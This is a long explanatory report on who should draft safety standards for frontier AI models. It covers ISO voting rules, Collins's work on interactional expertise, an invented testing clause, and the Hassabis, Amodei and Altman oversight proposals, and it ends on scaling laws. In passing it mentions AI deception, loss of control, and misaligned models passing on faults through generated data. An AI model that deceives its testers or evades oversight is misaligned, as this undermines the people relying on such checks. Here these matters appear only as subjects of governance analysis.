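# What technical knowledge a frontier AI safety standards committee needs

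## What the committee decides and the four kinds of knowledge it uses

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that developers have reached. A safety standard for frontier models is a written set of requirements that a developer must meet to keep such a model from causing serious harm. A standards committee drafts and approves those requirements. Its members need to understand how companies train the models, how testers measure what the models can do, how thieves might steal them, and how engineers decide that a dangerous machine is safe enough to use. Few people know all of that well, so whoever sets up the committee has to choose which experts to seat and which only to consult.

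HZN, Croatia's national standards body, gives the usual definition of a standard: a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. AI companies' own safety rules lack that consensus and outside approval. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, list the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions each one triggers. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It found the frameworks concrete and quick to change, but the companies often gave no reason for a threshold and did not explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The international standards had a mature structure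 for those steps, developed over decades of use in high-stakes industries, but they were abstract and not written with frontier AI in mind. A committee for frontier models would have to combine the two approaches.

### How a committee writes and approves a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out their shared procedure in the *Directives, Part 1*, revised this year (ISO/IEC, 2026). Their members are national standards bodies. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and at least four or five of those members must nominate experts to work on it. The experts form a working group and write a working draft. Those appointed by members act in a personal capacity. The wider committee then has at least eight weeks to comment, and drafts circulate until the chair judges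 that there is consensus. A twelve-week vote follows, and usually a six-week vote on the final text. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. National bodies that took no part in the work may also vote.

Consensus in this system means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. An objector has a right to be heard but no veto. The process is slow. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, unless they grant it a single extension of up to a year. A model at the frontier when members approved the project would probably be several generations old by that deadline.

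The voting rules also depend on members having technical expertise. ISO and IEC count a vote against a draft only if the voter attaches technical comments, while a vote in favour needs no reasons. A member who cannot follow the text can therefore help to pass it but cannot cast a valid vote against it. A member that consistently lacks the expertise to vote may step down to observer.

A member votes on the text, while a consulted expert answers questions and has no vote. ISO and IEC have several kinds of consulted expert. Partner organisations may comment but not vote, and the head of a working group may invite a guest for up to two meetings, after which the guest needs a formal appointment to stay. Their working-group experts fall between the two roles, since they write the draft but the national bodies vote on it. A small committee for frontier models might well have the same people write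 the draft and vote on it.

The committee writes the standard but does not check whether anyone meets it. A tester runs a model through a set of tasks and reports how it performed. An auditor examines a company's records and practices and decides whether the company met the requirements. ISO treats testing, auditing and certification as forms of conformity assessment, and under its "neutrality principle" a standard may not prefer one type of assessment to another. Because the committee decides what the tester has to look for and what the auditor will accept as a pass, its members need to know what a test can establish, but they don't need to know how to run one.

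### Four kinds of knowledge, and who might supply them

Knowledge of training and scaling covers how developers turn data and computing power into a model, and how the model's abilities change when they add more of either or train it further. A committee would use it to judge, for example, whether a model that a company trains for another month after the safety test could gain abilities that the test missed.

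Evaluation science deals with measuring what a model can do. A model may fail a hacking task because the task is beyond it, or because the testers gave it poor instructions and too few tools. To help a committee tell which, testers try to bring out the most the model can do. This is called *elicitation*, and much of evaluation science concerns how far to take it.

Security engineering covers how to protect the model and the computers around it. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A committee might ask which protections would stop a criminal gang from copying the weights, and which would also stop a foreign intelligence service.

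Risk analysis and assurance means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, and arguing from evidence that the risk is low enough. Engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The typical question is what a developer would have to show a sceptical reader, beyond test scores, to justify a release.

Four groups of people could supply this knowledge. *Builders* have worked on training a frontier model at the company developing it. Some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they learned it by doing and would find it hard to write down. *Independent evaluators* test frontier models without working for the developer, and may never have trained one. *Safety engineers* learned to analyse and argue for safety in another high-risk field, such as aviation, nuclear power or spaceflight. *Government generalists* are officials skilled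 in law, regulation and administration who have no specialist training in AI.

The groups do not match the subjects one to one. Developers evaluate their own models, and some of the company frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues read also provide for outside evaluators. No group on this list specializes in security, although developers have model weights to protect and evaluators test models for hacking skill. Generalists contribute legal drafting, which is outside the four subjects but necessary for every requirement.

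### Supplying a fact, judging evidence, drafting a requirement

Suppose the committee wants to limit how much a developer may change a model between the safety test and the release. It needs to know how much a model's abilities tend to change after a given amount of extra training. This is a question of fact, so someone who has observed such changes, or who has the data, can answer it in an afternoon without a vote.

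Someone also has to judge the answer, especially if two experts disagree or the answer suits the expert's employer. This is harder to delegate, because a member who asks a second expert whether to believe the first still has to decide which of them to trust.

Somebody also has to write requirements that an auditor can apply to an unwilling company. If the draft forbids "substantial" changes, a lawyer will ask what "substantial" means, and the builder who supplied the fact may never have had to define it. The committee can hire a drafter for the wording, but its members still have to see what that wording would allow.

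The competence a voting member needs most is judging, and a person may not need to have worked in a field to judge the work done in it. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have studied this problem for more than twenty years.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work and so add to it, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss and judge that work without doing it. The first is what people normally mean by "expertise". People acquire the second through long immersion in the conversation of practitioners. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, say that talk can teach an understanding of a practice but not the practice itself, and argue that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making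 technical judgements.

Collins has committees in mind. At the technical meetings he observed, including high-level ones at the US National Science Foundation, nobody calculated anything or ran an experiment. People talked, and at most they reported the results of calculations and experiments. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) likewise describes interactional expertise as the medium of peer review and review committees.

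Collins's own case is gravitational-wave physics, the search for tiny ripples in space produced by violent events such as two stars merging. He first interviewed the physicists in 1972, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences. He could not do a calculation, help build a detector or contribute to a paper. Even so, in 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, so LIGO only had to add length. Collins asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, an arrangement that the large detectors would need to have enough light. It had not, and Barish conceded that the new arrangement could bring noise of its own, though he expected tedious technical trouble, not a fundamental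 problem.

A committee member who asks whether a model had the same tools in the safety test as it will have after release is doing something similar. But Collins based his case on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. Collins's skill lay in understanding a dissenting builder well enough to press the point.

### The imitation-game test

To test whether such fluency is real, Collins and Evans adapted the imitation game, in which a judge puts written questions to hidden players and tries to tell who is pretending. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two rounds. In the earlier one, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine more physicists from the field read the disguised answers, knowing that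 Collins had written one of the two sets. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two mistook Collins for the physicist.

No judge got it right, but the rules favoured Collins. The organisers banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones such as who had supervised the player's doctorate, and edited the dialogues to remove signs of style. The test also involved only two players, one of whom had helped develop the theory being tested. Experiments with other groups give the idea some wider support. Blind people, who spend their lives talking with sighted people, passed as sighted 86 per cent of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13 per cent of the time.

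In 2015 Collins tried again with eight new questions and more players. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the shuffled answers out of 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from the gravitational-wave physicists |
|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 |
| Harry Collins | 25 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 |

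The astronomers' result matters most for a standards committee. The astronomer who did best told Collins that the answers drew on seminars, semi-popular articles and papers read as a member of peer-review and policy committees. Despite careers in physics and years of reading committee papers, the astronomers' results were much closer to the social scientists' than to Collins's. This suggests that general technical training does not give people the ability to discuss a neighbouring speciality, though the groups had only two and three members, so the exact gaps mean little.

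Collins also had two social scientists without knowledge of the field mark the same answers. They gave every group between 17 and 20 and could not distinguish the people who knew the subject from those who did not. A committee member in their position would find all confident witnesses equally convincing.

Interactional expertise also fades, as Collins acknowledges. By 2015 he was going to about one meeting a year, and he marked the physicists down on a question about underground detectors because he mistakenly thought they had the physics wrong. The field's understanding had changed in the ten years since he knew it best. A short conversation could fix gaps like that, but not his loss of familiarity with the people in the field. When a signal arrived in September 2015, 45 physicists wrote the emails he saved from the first two days, and he knew only about 20 of them. He reckons he would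 have known 40 a few years earlier.

That loss directly affects technical judgement. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming that gravitational waves he had reported in earlier years matched bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like work that might win a Nobel prize. Collins asked people in the field for their opinions and found that he was the only person who had read it, because Weber had so little credibility left. A committee member could not learn from reading the literature that the field had ignored the paper, or why.

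Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation can leave listeners feeling that they understand a science when they do not, and this applies to expert briefings. They also recall that Collins, after his argument with Barish, concluded that his expertise did not entitle him to a technical say in the physicists' decisions. He based this on his place in the community as an analyst rather than a scientist, not on what he knew. The theory makes it plausible that a person who has never trained a frontier model could judge evidence about training, but it does not automatically entitle that person to a vote. The ability is also hard to acquire, since Collins needed about a decade among physicists who let him in. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep outsiders away from the equivalent conversations, and because the field moves so fast, a committee member's understanding would probably become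 outdated sooner than his did.

### One invented clause

How much judging a committee has to do becomes plain from a single requirement. Here is an invented clause of the kind that a committee might draft:

> Before release, the developer shall test whether the model helps a lone attacker break into a company network, protect the model's weights against a named class of attacker, and show that the remaining risk is below a stated level.

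Nearly every phrase in it hides a decision.

| Words in the clause | Decision behind them | Knowledge the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Before release" | Does use by the company's own staff count as release? Does a trial with a few customers? | Legal drafting; risk analysis |
| "the model" | How much further training turns it into a new model that needs a new test? | Training and scaling |
| "test" | How much time, money and tooling must the testers put into elicitation, and do they switch the safeguards off? | Evaluation science; training and scaling, if elicitation includes further training |
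| "helps" | Compared with what: a search engine, last year's model, no help at all? How large must the difference be? | Evaluation science; risk analysis |
| "a lone attacker" | How skilled, how patient and how well funded? | Security engineering |
| "break into a company network" | A small firm with old software, or a bank with its own security team? | Security engineering; evaluation science, to build a realistic test |
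| "protect the model's weights" | Which measures are enough, and how far may they slow down staff who need the weights for their work? | Security engineering; training and scaling |
| "a named class of attacker" | Does the class include bribed employees or state intelligence services? | Security engineering |
| "show" | What counts as evidence, who reviews it, and what happens if it is inconclusive? | Risk analysis and assurance |
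| "the remaining risk" | Which harms count, and which safeguards may the developer assume will hold? | Risk analysis and assurance; security engineering |
| "below a stated level" | How much harm is tolerable, and in return for what benefit? | Risk analysis, to express the level; public judgement, to choose it |

The word "helps" can refer to a relative or an absolute increase in an attacker's chances. Suppose 2 in 100 lone attackers succeed without the model and 4 in 100 succeed with it. The model would fail a rule against doubling an attacker's chances but pass a rule against raising them by five percentage points. With only 100 attempts in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the committee also has to decide how large the test must be and who has the burden of proof when the result is unclear. A member could learn this statistical point by asking an evaluator, but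 would first have to notice that "helps" is ambiguous.

The parts of the clause also depend on one another. If a thief takes the weights, the safeguards in the developer's product no longer apply, so an estimate of the remaining risk has to include the chance of theft. If the committee names criminal gangs as the class of attacker, the security requirement does not cover theft by a foreign state, and the draft leaves unclear whether such theft still counts towards the remaining risk. A security engineer and a safety engineer who each read only the parts in their own field could both approve the draft and miss this gap.

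A committee of technical experts can put the stated level of risk into a form that an auditor can check, but it needs some authority from outside its expertise to choose that level. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that drafters tie every threshold to severity and likelihood and give their reasons for it. Safety engineers know how to do both, but their methods do not determine how much risk people ought to accept. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) linked judgements of acceptable risk to the social, economic and educational background of the society concerned.

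## Three views on who should write the standards

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies each proposed an outside body to check frontier models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the proposals were published within five weeks of one another, a period in which the US government twice restricted or delayed access to new models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modeled his on the private watchdog that polices American stockbrokers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic on the federal agency that certifies aircraft, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

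Hassabis and Amodei deal mainly with who tests a model and who can stop its release, and only briefly with who drafts the requirements. But any such plan rests on an assumption about who has the necessary knowledge. One view is that the companies building the models should lead, because they hold the knowledge and it changes from month to month. Another is that independent specialists should lead, because measuring a model and arguing for its safety are separate disciplines from building one. A third is that public institutions should lead, and hire or borrow the specialists they lack. Hardly anyone holds just one of these views. Hassabis's plan is closest to the first, but he would give most of the board seats to people from outside the companies.

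### Builders should lead

Tests for frontier models go out of date quickly. Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026) that progress is outpacing understanding of the technology and that even the experts disagree. He wants a standards body to revise its tests "perhaps quarterly to start", and to drop any test on which models already score too high to be usefully compared. On that schedule, the tests would change about twelve times in the 36 months that ISO and IEC normally allow for a single standard. Drafters working at that speed need to know what the newest models can do, and employees of the companies that build the models learn this first.

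Hassabis bases his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms pay for and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises. The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class". At first, companies would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous hacking and biology skills and for signs of deception, and would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs where national security is at stake. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

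Under this plan, the body would begin by developing its tests in consultation with the companies that build AI. Most of its money would come from industry, because it would need to attract first-rate technical staff and buy computing power for large-scale testing. The essay also gives board seats to independent technical experts and to representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for others to download and adapt. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis went further and described a board with an independent majority. He had in mind winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and other experts with strong credentials, alongside people from industry, government and open source.

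A Turing Award does not show that its holder knows how companies train models today, just as a career in physics did not make Collins's astronomers fluent in gravitational-wave research. Some prizewinners follow frontier training closely, but a committee that selects for eminence would still have to check whether each candidate does.

The companies already do some of this drafting together. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, every major frontier company except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, staff develop standard evaluation protocols, reporting requirements and methods for testing safeguards, drawing heavily on experts from member firms and elsewhere. The Forum published six papers between July 2024 and June 2025, on subjects such as capability thresholds and the parts of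 a safety framework. That is fast compared with ISO, but the Forum's papers, which its members help write, do not have to pass a vote that includes people who disagree with them.

People who oppose industry control still accept that companies hold much of the needed expertise. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue for keeping company money out of standards writing. But they also say that people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource, and that this expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and heard that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the traditional standards bodies. A traditional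 committee may therefore lack people who build frontier systems because their companies do not take part.

Hassabis does not expect the technical knowledge to stay where it is now. He wants the standards body to build up enough skill to write its own "held-out" tests, which the companies would not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass. If that is feasible, the builders would lead the test writing only at first. Hassabis does not say how long the change would take, or who would decide that the body was ready. His plan has moved quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) gave the body's planned name in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

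### The conflict-of-interest objection

A company that helps write a safety standard has a financial interest in a standard it can already meet. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the credit-rating business before 2008, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Public trust in the ratings collapsed during the financial crisis.

Critics also worry about FINRA's own record, and *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects their complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could use that label to warn investors about high-risk firms. SLCG Economic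 Consulting reviewed that year and identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has an interest because it advises law firms in securities disputes, but it worked from public information that others can check.

The bias could also make the rules too heavy for smaller developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, as Axios pointed out, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but the exemption wouldn't cover a small company whose model crosses the benchmark.

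Hassabis has a reply to most of these objections. Federal officials would oversee the body, independent members would outnumber the industry's, and the companies would not see the tests in advance. The open-source seats would represent the developers most likely to be harmed by rules that suit the big companies. If industry does not pay for large-scale testing, either taxpayers will have to or the body will have less computing power than the companies it is checking.

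The independent majority is the weakest part of that reply, because FINRA already has one. Its rules require public governors to outnumber industry representatives, yet Nguyen and her co-authors report a continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change over time and the board changes with them. However, most of the complaints against FINRA concern enforcement. A body can write sound rules and then fail to apply them, so the missing "restricted" labels are weak evidence about who should draft a standard. They are stronger evidence against Hassabis's plan than against a committee that only drafts, because he would have one organisation write the tests, run them and eventually decide which models may be sold.

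An independent majority can outvote the companies, but its members still depend on the companies' account of the facts if only company employees can explain a new training method. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the safety organisation LawZero, asked for a definite timetable to make the scheme mandatory and for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. An audit would catch a company that breaks a requirement, but it would not reveal that a company had talked the committee into weakening the requirement.

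### Independent specialists should lead

The case for independent specialists starts with the weaknesses of company self-assessment. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) identify two problems. Developers cannot fully anticipate how their systems will cause harm in the outside world, and they have reasons not to look too hard, since a safety team that raises doubts can delay a product. Better incentives would not solve the first problem. A close-knit team tends to censor its own doubts, and an outsider may ask about a danger the team has stopped discussing.

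Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which third parties verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards. The auditors would see confidential material such as model internals, training processes and records of decisions. There is some evidence that outsiders find safety problems, since government testers in the UK and the US discovered some before release, which the developers then fixed. An auditor who works with several companies can also compare them and notice a weakness they share, which no single developer can do.

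Older industries offer examples to follow and to avoid. In penetration testing, specialists hired to break into a company's systems look for unexpected weaknesses and chain small ones together, which a checklist would miss. Aviation has a strong safety record, but Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on a system that let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Accountancy shows that outsiders can review highly sensitive records under professional rules. But auditing also failed at Enron and Wirecard, which Brundage and colleagues cite as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. Independent specialists can therefore have the same conflict of interest as the companies that pay them.

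The paper is about checking compliance, so it bears only indirectly on who should draft the standards. It says that auditing needs meaningful standards to audit against, but it mostly leaves writing them to others. It also says auditors should define their own measures and criteria, and not just confirm that a company's chosen method gives the result it reported. The paper proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need final government approval. Under that arrangement, specialists would write the rules on how to test, and somebody else could still decide how much risk is tolerable.

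Their requirements for auditors could serve as a first draft of the requirements for a committee. They want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest subcontractors or a consortium where one organisation lacks some of it. They would also require a cooling-off period for people moving between industry and auditing, in either direction. A similar rule for a committee would keep former builders eligible while adding some distance from their old employers. One drawback, which the paper does not discuss, is that if training methods really do change every month, a builder who waits a year before joining brings knowledge that is a year old.

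At present the outsiders are less independent and less well informed than the proposal requires. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has, and depend on the companies' goodwill for further access and sometimes for funding. Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out deliberate deception by the company, but they consider the top two not yet feasible. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, which would presumably get more work if the plan went ahead.

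Safety engineers object instead to what everyone is measuring. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Engineers in this field look for hazards across a whole system, including its operators and managers. Leveson's central lesson is that reliability differs from safety. A part is reliable if it does what it should every time, but safety depends on how all the parts, people and procedures behave together in a particular setting. Dobbe gives the example of a facial recognition system that works perfectly and helps someone persecute a minority. Weather forecasts in aviation are often wrong, but pilots can fly safely with them because they get updated measurements and train for surprises.

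This matters for drafting because a committee of machine-learning experts will tend to write requirements about models. Dobbe thinks this has already happened in the *International AI Safety Report*, to which 96 experts contributed. Its glossary defines the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and its definition of a system leaves out the people who use it. Dobbe's earlier *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts instead from the hazard, which Leveson defines as a system state that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. A drafter trained in system safety would read the invented clause about a lone attacker and ask who monitors the model's use, how quickly they can cut off someone's access, and what happens if they are asleep.

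Dobbe also objects to committees that split the work by discipline. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had separate working groups for technical and non-technical measures, and he argues that accidents often come from the interaction between the two. If he is right, a safety engineer on the committee would need a say over both the chapter on risk and the chapter on testing, instead of handling risk while the builders write about testing.

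The evaluators and the safety engineers agree that companies should not be the sole judges of their own safety, but they would write different standards. Brundage and colleagues take the systems view into account and want auditors to examine the whole company. Dobbe goes much further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can state in advance all the settings in which people will use such a model. He would rather use something simpler in many safety-critical settings. A committee that invites him should expect him to question whether it should write a standard for the model at all. He published his brief within about two weeks of the report he was criticising and meant it to start a discussion, so he argues for system safety methods without demonstrating them on a frontier model.

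### Public institutions should lead

Supporters of the third view start with government authority. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks in those areas were unacceptable.

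Amodei doesn't claim that officials already have the expertise. He repeats an old argument against regulation, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and says he gave it weight in 2023 and 2024. At that time Anthropic preferred laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and test results, so that legislators could see where the risks were and then write narrow rules to deal with them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough. Under his plan, the evaluator could be a public agency or a set of private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, which would also give the government access to testing skill it lacks.

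In the *Financial Times* in July 2026, Altman called for a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Axios reports that the reward for compliance would be access to frontier models and markets. OpenAI had also published a plan for the US, eight days before Anthropic published its own. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. It also notes that most of what the plan needs to work does not exist yet, and that much of the work of building it falls to policymakers. The missing pieces include the definitions of the thresholds, which a standards committee would have to write.

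Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy offer the most detailed division of labour. Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute. They would split the job into three parts with separate finances:

| Function | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
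| Write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested" | A process free of industry influence | Non-industry sources only |
| Build and maintain shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks | AI companies |
| Evaluate the models | Public-interest institutions, for example the research organisation RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology | AI companies in part, under multi-year agreements that also guarantee access to models |

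Hassabis argues for industry money mainly because large-scale testing needs computing power and highly paid engineers, but a committee that drafts requirements needs much less of either. The companies would lend technical staff to build the shared tools, which would bring their knowledge into the system without letting them write the standards.

This separation may be incomplete, though, because the people who build a measuring tool decide what it can measure. Suppose the shared tools test whether a model can finish a hacking task in an hour but not whether it can keep up an attack for a week. The committee could write a limit on week-long attacks, but auditors would have no agreed way to check it. Someone on the drafting side would have to know enough about test design to notice the gap and ask for a different tool.

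Nguyen and her co-authors do not want the state to write the tests either. They would have a small group with security clearances tell evaluators what the intelligence agencies know about threats, to make the tests more realistic. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. They also want to make evaluation a profession, with stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop people from using it as a stepping stone to a job at an AI company. They propose that a small coalition draft the first design, working with the companies and the government, and argue that industry cannot supply its own neutral convener.

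The main objection is that governments struggle to hire and keep the people they would need. Brundage and colleagues raise it when arguing for private auditors, and add that concentrating all AI oversight in one institution would be unwise. Another concern is political control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Recent events at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing frontier models, partly support both concerns. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Kahn reports that Fall had the job because the administration had replaced its first choice, who once worked for Anthropic. A government that disqualifies people for having worked at a frontier company will find it hard to hire people who have built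 frontier models, even if it pays well.

### Leaving the newest issues to other bodies

Governments can refer in their laws to standards from ISO and IEC, which are independent, non-governmental organisations, instead of writing every standard themselves. Roberts and Ziosi conclude from their interviews that these bodies should keep to "trailing-edge" issues, meaning well-established problems on which experts have reached some agreement. They would leave "leading-edge" technical questions, such as how to run the newest model tests, to more agile organisations. The traditional bodies would write high-level standards on processes and management, and their partners would write detailed technical specifications to support them.

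Speed is part of the reason. A faster track exists, but the paper raises the concern that it makes things easier for corporate drafters because fewer people scrutinise the text. The other part is the difficulty of participating. One interviewee thought that a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Another contrasted people whom big technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Large companies also place experts on several national committees at once, which gives them influence over several votes. An independent expert with the right technical knowledge could lose to a company representative who knows the procedure better.

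Roberts and Ziosi considered whether newer groups should replace the old bodies, as happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded and ISO did not, but they rejected the comparison. Internet companies needed common standards because their equipment would not work together without them. A safety standard mainly protects other people, so a company has less reason to make it strict unless outsiders press for it. This also weakens the first view, since fast, well-informed drafters may still write a weak standard if they have little to gain from a strong one.

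The study used fairness in language models as its example and does not claim that it represents every issue. Fairness is unusually hard to standardise across borders. One interviewee said that a system built to satisfy an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in the UK. Experts might agree sooner on whether a model can help someone break into a network. The argument about speed applies to both issues, but it does not settle who should do the leading-edge work, because the organisations Roberts and Ziosi suggest as partners include industry consortia and government AI safety institutes.

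### Where the views part

The views differ first over whether someone who has never trained a frontier model can judge what builders say about training. Hassabis needs the answer to be yes eventually, because otherwise his independent board could only listen to what the companies tell it. Collins's research suggests that such judgment is possible after long immersion among practitioners. The builders' case would be stronger if there were a requirement that a well-briefed outsider with access to the data would still get wrong. If outsiders make mistakes only because companies withhold data, that supports a disclosure rule rather than a committee seat for builders.

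Evaluation raises a similar doubt. Outsiders may fail to bring out a model's full ability because they lack access and money, or because they lack skills that people acquire only by training models. These problems need different remedies, since a law can compel access but not skill. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say that there is no settled science of frontier assessment and that results often carry unreported uncertainty. If so, a company's own evaluators may be no better than outsiders at interpreting a score, even if they can get a higher one.

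The case for independent specialists also depends on whether methods from other fields work on AI. Penetration testers already attack software, so their methods should transfer to an AI company's network. Aviation methods may transfer less well, because an aircraft type changes slowly and has a known purpose. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Dobbe would say that an AI system's lack of a fixed purpose is itself the hazard, which makes safety engineers more necessary but also makes the job less like the one they trained for.

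In Amodei's plan, a government blocks a release based on tests it may not have run, and Brundage and colleagues would have governments supervise auditors whose technical work many officials could not repeat. In other fields, governments supervise such work by making rules about who may check, how independent they must be and what happens to them if they are negligent. An official who understands neither test could still require two separate evaluations and the publication of any disagreement. But if the two evaluators disagree a week before a release, someone with authority has to decide which to believe.

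## Training and scaling know-how

Builders have the strongest case for a vote on clauses that depend on how companies train models. A large training run occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months, and much of what the staff learn from it is never published. At least four kinds of clause depend on that knowledge: those that define what counts as a new model, set when a developer must repeat its tests, specify how to count computing power, and forbid training practices that make a model harder to oversee later.

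### From plan to finished model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, and software adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

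A company can't afford to train its largest model several times to see what works. Engineers instead fit equations called scaling laws to many small runs and use them to predict a big one. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the average prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the run, and the small runs supply the other constants. Both fractions shrink as N and D grow, so engineers can work out how best to split a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which had used a similar amount of computing power. Anyone can read that result, but the constants depend on a company's own data and design, and the leading companies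 rarely publish theirs.

A safety standard could use the same method. Under METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, the developer commits to fitting scaling laws to forecast how much training would take its models past a danger threshold. But these laws predict errors in guessing text much better than they predict skill at tasks such as breaking into a network. In November 2026 OpenAI nevertheless proposed perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a common basis for safety thresholds, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity is the prediction error on a different scale. A value of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes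 that companies' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. A perplexity limit needs a fixed text and a fixed unit, which a statistician could have told the committee without ever having trained a frontier model.

Engineers next choose the data. They remove duplicates and junk, then train small models on different mixtures of books, code and web pages to see which works best. Companies say little about the outcome. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the safety document released with the model, mentions "rigorous filtering" and the removal of some personal and explicit material. Some training data now comes from other models, which can pass on their faults. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI therefore wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned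 model, including for generating data and grading.

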